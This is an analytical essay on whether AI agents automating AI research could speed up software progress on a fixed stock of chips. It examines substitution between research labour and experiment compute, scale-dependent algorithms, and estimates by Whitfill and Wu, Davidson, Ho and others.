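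Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, with about $18,000 of compute. But the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models," and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

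### How many of each?

The count below includes each optimiser recipe as one finding and the two parts of Hiverge's speedrun record as separate findings. It excludes Anthropic's speed test, which repeats a fixed exercise, and the claims about Recursive's system.

| Type of find | Number | Tried on a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Faster code | 5 | At least one, the kernel now used to train Gemini |
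| Tuned recipes | About 24 | 20, as one bundle in a 24-layer model |
| New designs | 5 | 4, of which one did not transfer cleanly |

The five new designs are CFDN, the supervision method, Hiverge's gates and the two structural changes from Karpathy's second round. Only the first two could plausibly be original ideas, and CFDN builds on published work. The 1.3-billion-parameter test of CFDN used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude less than a frontier run uses.

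These numbers are a poor guide to how often agents succeed. In July, METR (2026) warned that reports of agents' contributions favour successes and that the size of those contributions is hard to compare with human effort. The first autoresearch run kept about 3% of its trials, and nobody has retested the other 97% in a larger model. As in Barnett's catalogue, any good ideas that failed the small test are missing from the record.

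Anthropic argues that it may not matter much if AI agents miss a few big ideas, because breakthroughs such as the Transformer arrive years apart and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says Claude already does this well. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the past gain, measured in compute, to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Agents that excel at incremental work could therefore keep research productive and still fall short of the historical rate of software progress.

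### Pace inside the laboratories

The companies' own figures show a large rise in activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computation a day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over the six months to mid-August, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

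Anthropic's figures are also striking but hard to convert into a rate of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

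Even so, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reports no sustained 2× acceleration in overall progress. The two results are compatible if agents speed up only part of the work. If they made 60% of it four times faster and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go about 1.8 times faster. Anthropic says human code review is already a bottleneck, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its activity figures.

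Both laboratories took their own measurements, and outsiders can't check the underlying data. OpenAI calls its methods preliminary, and both laboratories used AI systems to judge whether agents had succeeded at their tasks. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's available compute had also grown significantly, so its figures don't show how many more experiments agents would make possible on a fixed stock of chips.

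## Can more research labour replace experiment compute?

Nobody yet knows how well research labour can replace experiment compute. The main attempt to measure this used data from four AI companies and got two opposite answers. Labour seemed to replace raw compute easily, but near-frontier experiments hardly at all. The more a company has to test ideas close to full size, the less it gains from adding researchers without adding chips.

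### Returns to research effort

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI software:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

The left side is the speed at which software efficiency, A, improves. K is experiment compute, L is research labour (from people or AI systems), and F combines K and L into research effort. θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, the same effort always yields the same percentage improvement, and if it is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort.

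With β = 1 − φ, the growth rate of A is θ × F^λ / A^β. When research effort grows at a constant rate, software can grow at a constant rate only if F^λ and A^β grow equally fast. Software then doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort, and this ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

The threshold of 1 comes from letting AI systems do the research, assuming for now that experiments need no compute. If software becomes A times more efficient, the same chips run A times as many automated researchers, so F grows in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, which means r is greater than 1.

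Near the threshold, progress speeds up or slows down gradually. If β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, returns are 1.2, and a first doubling of six months shortens to three months by the eleventh doubling, after a thousandfold gain. If λ is 0.4 instead, returns are 0.8, and the eleventh doubling takes a year.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the same formula for automated labour, compute multiplied by efficiency, and notes that this describes an explosion in efficiency, in which the chips run ever more copies of an AI system but the copies do not get smarter. The result is therefore something of a lower bound, since the automated researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

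Historical estimates put r above the threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. Ho and Whitfill measure effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Residual connections, for instance, came to language models from computer vision.

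These estimates also treat labour as the input that grows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise leaves experiment compute out of its model, while acknowledging that compute could be a strong complement to labour and so hold back progress. The simplest way to include it is

F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ)

where γ is the weight on compute. With K fixed, a doubling of labour raises effort by a factor of only 2^(1 − γ), so the returns that matter for software-only acceleration shrink from r to (1 − γ) × r.

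If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, γ equals compute's share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, which leaves about two thirds for compute. Multiplying the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 by labour's one-third share gives 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold. Forethought assumes the same formula but still considers the returns high enough for acceleration, so the disagreement is about the size of the returns or the weight on labour.

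### When labour rises a thousandfold

The formula K^γ × L^(1 − γ) builds in one particular answer to how easily labour replaces compute. The general measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. The version with a free choice of σ, known as the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, is

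F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table holds compute fixed, gives compute and labour equal weight, and raises labour by a factor of 1,000. Research effort starts at 1.

| Elasticity σ | ρ | Effort with 1,000× labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 4.5× | 5× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 0 | 32× | no ceiling |
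| 2 | 0.5 | 270× | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 330× | no ceiling |

When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, the two are complements. Extra researchers soon run out of experiments to analyse, and research effort approaches a ceiling. At 1, there is no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in labour raises effort only about threefold. Above 1, the two are substitutes, and labour alone can raise effort almost in proportion.

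Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for software progress to accelerate without limit in each case. If σ > 1, φ + λ must exceed 1, which is the same as returns above 1. If σ = 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1. If σ < 1, effort has a ceiling, so φ itself must exceed 1. Progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

A ceiling would still allow a burst of faster progress. With σ = 0.7 and unlimited labour, effort would jump fivefold and then stay there while improvements became harder to find. The growth rate would fall back to its starting level once software had improved by a factor of 5^r, which is about 7× if returns (r) are 1.2 and about 22× if they are 1.9. The 7× result may explain a claim by Epoch AI, which took an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing and concluded that software-only acceleration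 would fizzle out after less than a tenfold gain. Tom Davidson, who quotes the claim in his essay for Forethought, could not tell where the tenfold figure came from.

The ceiling depends on the weights as much as on the elasticity. At σ = 0.83, raising compute's weight from a half to two thirds lowers it from 32× to under 8×.

### Near-frontier experiments as the input

If small tests reliably showed what works at full size, the useful measure of experiment compute would be total FLOP. If gains change with scale in ways small tests miss, researchers have to test near the size of the largest run, and the useful measure is how many such tests they can afford. Whitfill and Wu define it as

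E = x × K / T

where T is the compute used for training frontier models and x is how many times smaller than a frontier run an informative experiment can be. A company with 10²⁷ FLOP for research, a largest run of 10²⁶ and tests at 1% of full size can run 1,000 near-frontier experiments. If research compute and the largest run both grow tenfold, it can still run only 1,000. Better algorithms don't raise the number either, because they make each FLOP more productive in the experiments and the frontier run alike.

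With a fixed stock of chips, K and T both stop growing, so E stays constant, as raw compute does. The choice between E and raw compute therefore affects the forecast mainly through the elasticity that each implies for the past. Over the past decade, a FLOP became much cheaper relative to a researcher's wage, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies responded by spending a smaller share of their research budgets on wages, which means they were buying more of a cheaper input if raw compute is the right measure, or paying more for an input they could not do without if E is.

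### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). For each company and year, they estimated headcount, wages, the rental price of compute and the compute used for training. They then fitted two equations, each with a separate constant for every company:

Compute as the input: ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

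Near-frontier experiments as the input: ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln T

Here w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The elasticity is the slope on relative prices, which measures how strongly compute per employee rises when compute gets cheaper relative to labour. The results below include several of their robustness checks, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
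|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages used to correct for confounding | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

With an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, a thousandfold rise in labour would increase research effort 330-fold. An elasticity below zero has no meaning in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

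The estimate of 2.58 is less secure than the first four rows suggest. If better algorithms get more out of each FLOP, research compute has become cheaper than chip prices indicate, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this result as qualitatively similar to the others, but it is below 1, which would put a ceiling on research effort. They also point out that adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the slope dramatically, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. This is evidence against the compute version, though both versions could be wrong.

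The near-frontier estimate has a worse problem. The researchers had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments per company constant. The equation then tests only whether headcount moved with relative prices, after accounting for the size of training runs. It barely did, which in the model implies strict complementarity. The close fit (an R² of 0.98) is not reassuring, because training compute is on both sides of the equation.

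The fixed ratio of experiment compute to training compute is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. That would make experiment compute nine times training compute instead of a third of it, though the two figures may define experiments differently. An error in the ratio would affect the estimated elasticity only if the error changed over time.

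Other inputs are also rough. The headcounts include product and operations staff, some wages come from job postings, and the researchers had to guess which GPUs each company used in each year. The listed years add up to 25 observations, but the main equations use 27. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, with others, the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

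### Davidson's replies

Davidson starts from estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy, which range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Applied to AI research with equal weights, these values would cap the pace of software progress at between 2 and 100 times today's. He gives the estimates little weight because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research would multiply labour by orders of magnitude. Estimates of ρ also tend to be higher when measured over longer periods, because firms reorganise to use whatever has become abundant, and automated researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

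Both points are reasonable, but the warning about extrapolation applies equally to an optimistic value of ρ. The long-run evidence also comes from economies in which capital kept growing, so it doesn't show what happens when one input stays fixed.

Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown by perhaps eight orders of magnitude and research labour by three or four. If σ were 0.7, a 10,000-fold rise in the ratio of compute to labour would have cut compute's share of research spending from half to about 2%. But companies spend more on compute than on researchers. σ could be 0.7 only if compute was so scarce in 2012 that it carried about 99% of the weight and extra researchers would have been almost useless.

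This argument is strong when the input is measured in raw compute but weak when it is measured in near-frontier experiments. If labour and experiments are complements, and each company could run about the same number of near-frontier experiments throughout the decade while its workforce grew, then compute's share should have risen, as it did.

Davidson's point that progress continued while the world's supply of near-frontier experiments shrank may not apply to a single company. A developer that raised its spending from $1 million to $100 million per model could still spend an additional 50% of that amount on 500 tests, each at 0.1% of full size. The number of tests each leading company could run could have stayed the same while the worldwide number fell.

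Economic estimates are based on the number of workers and don't allow for workers becoming smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Abundant labour could also be used to design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the system. He therefore finds a maximum speed below 10× implausible and one below 30× fairly implausible, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

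Those speeds are intuitions, and eight guesses about human talent are weak evidence for them. The formula also counts better researchers as more labour, and the ceiling applies to any amount of labour. Better researchers can raise the ceiling only by learning more from each FLOP of experiment, which means a larger x in the definition of E. If automated researchers learned to extrapolate from tests at 0.1% of full size instead of 1%, the same chips would support ten times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant, so their estimates don't measure how much it could increase. Effects that appear only near full size would limit the gain, as would having to wait for one experiment to finish before designing the next.

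**More efficient algorithms.** Algorithms that use half the compute let a company run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability as well as twice as many automated researchers. Forethought observes that past algorithmic improvements did make experiments and training runs more efficient. If software efficiency multiplies both inputs equally, the production function becomes

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(A × K, A × L)^λ = θ × A^(φ + λ) × F(K, L)^λ

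Acceleration no longer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Both inputs grow together, so neither can hold back the other, and returns above 1 are enough. This is the strongest reply to the objection that a fixed stock of chips means a fixed amount of experimentation.

Whether more research labour can replace experiment compute depends on whether training efficiency and inference efficiency grow at similar rates. Experiments mostly consist of training models, while automated researchers use inference compute to generate text and code. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute. If σ is below 1 and the compute needed per experiment falls more slowly than the compute needed for automated labour, experiments become the bottleneck. In a model that treats the two efficiencies separately, sustained acceleration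 normally requires returns to research above 1 in both.

Scale dependence makes unequal rates more likely. Cunningham and colleagues read Gundlach and colleagues' work as showing algorithmic progress of about 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. Over four years, that would cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 5 for a small run and 39 for a frontier run. A company that relied on small experiments would gain much less from past algorithmic progress than the headline rates imply. If it relied on near-frontier experiments, the efficiency gain would cancel out, as in the formula for E.

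The gain cancels only if the company keeps using better algorithms to make its largest model more capable. It could instead train models of the same capability with less and less compute. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, matching today's largest model would take a tenth of the FLOP, so the company could run ten times as many tests near that level with the same compute.

During the freeze, AI labour gets cheaper and more plentiful but not smarter, which is the efficiency explosion that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes. The company could later use its enormous workforce to develop a more capable model, but by then it would have learned little about which ideas work beyond the frozen level. The number of near-frontier experiments it could run would also drop again as soon as it scaled up.

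Finally, Davidson argues that it would be enough for one path to better AI to avoid the compute bottleneck. Improving the data, or the software around an existing model, might require few large experiments. Automated researchers would concentrate on the path where their labour was most useful.

In a discouraging early test, METR measured how much AI agents speed up nanoGPT training as spending on them rises. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors' returns held up much better. The agents' costs included both their own computation and GPU time for experiments, so the levelling off may reflect a shortage of good ideas more than a shortage of compute. Still, it shows that spending on abundant labour can run into diminishing returns quickly. The agent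 results come from a single run on one kind of task, and newer agents may do better.

Davidson tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, defining it as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year without new hardware. He thinks compute is unlikely to block the early stages, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. In the CES formula with equal weights, however, these values give similar results only for smaller increases in labour. Multiplying labour by 10 raises research effort 2.8× at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2× at ρ = 0, while multiplying it by 1,000 raises research effort 10× and 32×, respectively.

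### How strong is the feedback loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues try to bypass the elasticity of substitution by measuring the whole feedback loop. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort improves software. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

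returns to research × rise in research effort per index point × index points per unit of software progress

They calculate the returns by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs. They take both to be about 3× a year, which gives returns of 1. The third number is about 6.5, so each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. With returns of 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points to produce the next doubling of software on time, or increase by about 15% for each index point.

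The observed figure is lower, at about 9% per point, and the researchers think even that is very likely too high. It comes from spreading the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when the benefits of AI for engineering were not clearly above zero. The researchers conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening.

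The calculation treats a fourfold gain in staff productivity as a fourfold gain in research effort. With compute fixed and labour weighted at one third, four times as much labour would multiply effort by only about 1.6, a gain of 3% per point. The loop would then need to be about five times stronger to sustain itself. Naam reaches a similar estimate, roughly 5 to 10 times, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, though he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

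The threshold is also very sensitive to the assumed rate of software progress. The table varies only that rate and keeps research inputs growing at 3× a year.

| Software progress per year | Returns to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (small scale, from Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× (frontier scale, from Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.83 | 18% |
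| 3× (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10× (Ho's best guess, including post-training) | 2.1 | 7% |

At 10× a year, the loop would already sustain itself if the 9% figure were right, but at the small-scale rate it would be far from doing so. The estimates in the first and last rows measure different things, but any of them could be defended as the relevant one. Input growth is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs are now growing faster than 3× a year and software is not, returns are lower than the calculation assumes.

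Scale dependence causes another difficulty. The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, so applying it to software assumes that making algorithms ten times better raises capability as much as using ten times more compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast this assumption with an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. While T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until T grows.

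The researchers also offer a less pessimistic explanation of the same history. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Economists call this directed technical change. The researchers conclude that rapid self-improvement on fixed compute may still be possible, but probably only if research changes direction in this way.

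*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a newer estimate, which METR made in a November report commissioned by Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in a year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Even if the pace did double, the feedback loop between AI assistance and AI progress could be too weak to sustain itself, especially if the supply of chips was growing at the same time.

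### Experiments that could measure substitution

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but expect it to be expensive. As cheaper options, they suggest that companies could use AI labour in place of human researchers, or ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

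The survey would be a poor way to measure the elasticity, because doubling one input has similar effects across the possible values. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with the two inputs weighted equally.

| Elasticity σ | 2× labour | 10× labour | 100× labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.38× | 2.4× | 3.7× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 3.2× | 10× |
| 2.58 | 1.47× | 4.6× | 35× |

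No manager could reliably tell a gain of 1.38× from one of 1.47×. The survey could still help estimate the current weights on compute and labour, which are also inputs to the calculations above. To measure the elasticity, researchers would have to vary labour by a factor of at least 10, and preferably 100. That is impractical with people but feasible with AI agents, provided their work is good enough to substitute for that of human researchers.

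To test for scale dependence, researchers could develop algorithms under several compute limits, then train the best one from each at increasing sizes to see whether those developed with little compute still work. They could also keep the algorithm fixed and vary the data to find out how much software progress depends on new methods. A few hundred GPUs would be enough for the smaller runs, but only a handful of companies could check whether an idea works at frontier scale, because that takes a frontier-sized run.

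## Could scale dependence make software-only acceleration more likely?

Scale dependence lowers estimates of how fast software would improve on a fixed stock of chips, but it also makes some new ideas worth more to a company that already has a lot of compute. Anson Ho stresses the first effect and thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely because of it. Tillman, who wrote Forethought's August 2026 notes on scale-dependent algorithms, argues that the net effect could go either way.

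### Credit for research and credit for scaling

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho argues that existing models of software-only acceleration overstate the returns to research effort because none that he knows of counts growth in training runs as a source of software progress. They attribute that progress to research effort alone, or to research effort and experiment compute.

Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the usual method of measuring algorithmic progress would show progress even if developers had found nothing new since the Transformer and had only trained larger models.

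Measured progress can be split into two factors:

yearly progress = gain from scaling known algorithms × gain from new discoveries

The fits of Gundlach and colleagues put the first factor at about 1.48× a year for the Transformer, measured at the LSTM's budget. Dividing the measured total of 3× a year by this factor leaves about 2× for new discoveries. If training runs stopped growing, the first factor would drop to 1, and software efficiency would double every 12 months instead of every 7.6.

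The effect on returns depends on how fast research inputs grew. Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated this for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Spending on compute grew about 3.7× a year and staff about 2.3×. With two thirds of the weight on compute, research inputs grew about 3.2× a year, so software progress of 3× a year implies returns just below 1. The table applies two versions of Ho's correction. One removes the 1.48× a year from scaling. The other removes half of software progress, measured in logarithms, which is roughly what Forethought found for a field held at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

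| Measured software progress | Returns, uncorrected | Returns without the 1.48× | Returns without half of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 10× a year | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The second row includes a correction in the other direction. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson pointed out that the usual estimate of 3× a year is too conservative, and Ho's best guess is 10×. He expects the higher rate to raise estimates of the returns several-fold, but with these inputs it roughly doubles them, because returns are calculated by comparing logarithms. If half of the growth came from scaling, the two corrections nearly cancel.

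However, the two corrections may not apply to the same estimates. The 3× figure comes from data that stretch back to 2012 and include many LSTMs, so the Transformer's growing advantage could have inflated it. The highest published estimates, such as MIRI's 16× to 60×, measure how little compute recent developers needed to match a fixed capability. Training bigger Transformers doesn't reduce the compute a Transformer needs to reach a fixed capability, so those estimates need less correction for scaling, although distillation from larger models may inflate them. Ho also isn't sure that software improved as fast before post-training became important. If the weight on labour is only one third, freezing experiment compute would reduce every figure in the table to less than 1.

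Ho leans towards thinking an explosion won't happen, but gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. In the comments on the essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, he says he had in mind limits on both training and experiment compute. His estimate is within Davidson's range of 10% to 40% for a jump of the same size, and Davidson says it is hard to know whether he disagrees with Epoch AI about the overall conclusion.

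Forethought's later paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a higher estimate than Ho's 15%. It puts about a 60% chance on the explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance on it compressing more than ten. The 60% and Ho's 15% refer to events of similar size, because five orders of magnitude is about three years of combined progress if software improves 10× a year and training compute 4.1×.

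### One discovery at three levels of compute

How much of a gain counts as discovery depends on how much compute the field had when it made the discovery. The table illustrates this with the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, measured at the LSTM's budget, in three hypothetical histories.

| Training compute | Gain on discovery | Later gain from scaling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 26× | none | 26× |
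| Grows from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP | 26× | 13× | 340× |
| Fixed at 10²² FLOP | 340× | none | 340× |

In the third history, compute never grows, but software improves as much as in the second, all at once. Ho is right that a field with frozen compute would lose the steady yearly gain from scaling, but new discoveries could still be large. If compute had frozen at 10²² FLOP before anyone had thought of the Transformer, inventing it would still have brought an enormous gain.

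### Pools of ideas that compute unlocks

Tillman develops this into a general argument by comparing two pictures of research. In the first, researchers draw improvements from a single pool, and each improvement is worth the same at any scale. More compute allows more experiments, but larger experiments don't make good ideas easier to recognise.

In the second picture, each level of compute has its own pool of ideas. A pool opens when training runs become large enough for its ideas to matter, and researchers gradually explore it as more of them get access to that much compute. An idea worth 3× today might be worth 100× if it were discovered later, when runs were larger. If a company stopped adding chips soon after a pool opened, most of the pool's ideas would still be undiscovered. A software intelligence explosion at 10³² FLOP might therefore produce many algorithms that nobody could have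 used at 10²⁷.

The second picture also makes past progress a worse guide to future progress. Someone who accepts it should lower their estimate of progress at fixed compute, as Ho does, but should also be less certain of that estimate. The lower estimate makes an extreme gain less likely, while the added uncertainty can make it more likely. To use invented numbers, suppose a forecaster's best guess is that software would improve 100-fold in a year on frozen chips, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. A 100,000-fold gain then has a chance of about 0.1%. If the best guess falls to 30-fold but the standard deviation doubles, the chance rises to about 4%. The wider spread also makes a year with almost no progress more likely.

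Past innovations support the pool picture only partly. The Transformer, the largest known gain, doesn't fit well. It already beat the LSTM several times over at 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP, far less than researchers were using in 2017, so the field lacked the idea rather than the compute. The Chinchilla correction fits better, since it gave almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP and about 18× at 10²⁴. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems may also fit, because a model has to solve some of the problems before it can learn from them. For future innovations, Tillman relies on analogies. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that no other primate can. This is suggestive, but we can infer little from it about how many useful training algorithms exist at 10³² FLOP.

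Tillman also claims that scale makes good ideas easier to notice. Someone who built a Transformer badly in 2026, in a world that had never seen one, might get a 100× advantage over the LSTM instead of 1,000×, and nobody would overlook that. Because larger runs would make the algorithms hard to miss, Tillman doubts a proposal called *AI 2040*, which would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.

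This is partly right, but the best test size can be far below the frontier. A gain of 1.05× at 10¹⁸ FLOP takes about 40 runs per method to detect. If the advantage grows as in the original invented example, it is about 1.7× at 10¹⁹ and one run per method is enough, so the larger test uses a quarter of the compute. A test at 10²⁰ would use ten times as much compute as the one at 10¹⁹ and be little more likely to reveal the advantage. Near-frontier tests are necessary only for methods that still underperform at medium scale.

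### A few large tests or many small ones

A company with a fixed stock of chips can still run some large experiments. The number depends on how much compute it keeps for research. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

Suppose a company's largest run uses 10²⁶ FLOP and the company has nine times that much compute for a year of experiments, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Its 10,000 automated researchers each propose one idea a day. The company tests every idea at 10¹⁹ FLOP, promotes the best 1% to a test 100 times larger, and repeats.

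| Size of test (FLOP) | Ideas tested in a year | Share of experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 3.65 million | 4% |
| 10²¹ | 36,500 | 4% |
| 10²³ | 365 | 4% |
| 10²⁵ | 4 | 4% |

The whole programme uses about a sixth of the compute available for experiments, and even its smallest test uses ten times as much compute as the largest runs of Gundlach and colleagues. The number of ideas limits how large each test can be. With a million automated researchers instead of 10,000, the first round alone would need four times the company's whole experiment budget. To keep that round at 4% of the budget, the company would have to shrink the first test to 10¹⁷ FLOP. Fixed compute therefore leads to small tests only when research labour has grown enormously, and even then a company could avoid them by having its researchers choose ideas more carefully before testing.

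The real margin would be narrower. According to Epoch AI, experiments keep chips less busy than final training runs do because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. The automated researchers also have to run on the same chips. A company could move chips over from serving customers, but this would help only once. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so moving all of its inference compute into research would have increased its combined training and research compute by about 45%.

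OpenAI recently gained room for large experiments without freezing anything. Its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. The company could therefore run more tests at any given fraction of a full-size run. Even so, OpenAI says compute limits research and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

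In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress under tight limits. Export controls restricted DeepSeek's access to the best chips, but it still built a frontier model, and Josephson says its most useful innovations were ones that work best at scale. However, DeepSeek was short of chips only compared with its largest rivals. Its experiments on fine-grained experts alone used about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and it could also borrow ideas that richer companies had already tested. The case shows what a company can achieve with a mid-sized stock of chips, but it is weaker evidence of what is possible with a stock that never grows.

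### Ho's two ways past the limit

Ho sees two ways for software to improve quickly without larger training runs. Researchers might find an innovation that scales extremely well, even if it looks unimpressive in small models, or they might find a large number of scale-invariant ones. He thinks both are probably hard, "otherwise, why haven't we found these innovations already?" He concedes that a data centre full of genius-level AI researchers might find what people have missed.

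The value of a single innovation that scales well depends on the level at which compute stops growing and the level at which the new method overtakes the old one. The next table assumes a method whose exponent is 39% larger than the modern Transformer's, the same proportional increase as from the LSTM to the Transformer. The gain is how much more compute the modern Transformer would need to match the new method.

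| Largest training run (FLOP) | Gain if the new method starts to win at 10¹⁸ | Gain if it starts to win at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 210× | 1× |
| 10²⁷ | 3,100× | 15× |
| 10³² | 270,000× | 1,300× |

A method that starts to win at 10¹⁸ FLOP would be about 6× better at 10²⁰. Large companies can afford tests of that size, so Ho's question is a strong objection here. If such methods were common, somebody should have found one. A method that starts to win at 10²⁴ FLOP could easily have gone unnoticed, but it would be worth only about 15× to a company that froze its compute at 10²⁷. It would be worth 1,300× at 10³², so Tillman's argument becomes much stronger if compute keeps growing for years before the freeze. These gains assume that both curves stay straight over many orders of magnitude. If Liu and Gore are right that Transformers share one exponent, the new method would also have to be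 a different kind of architecture.

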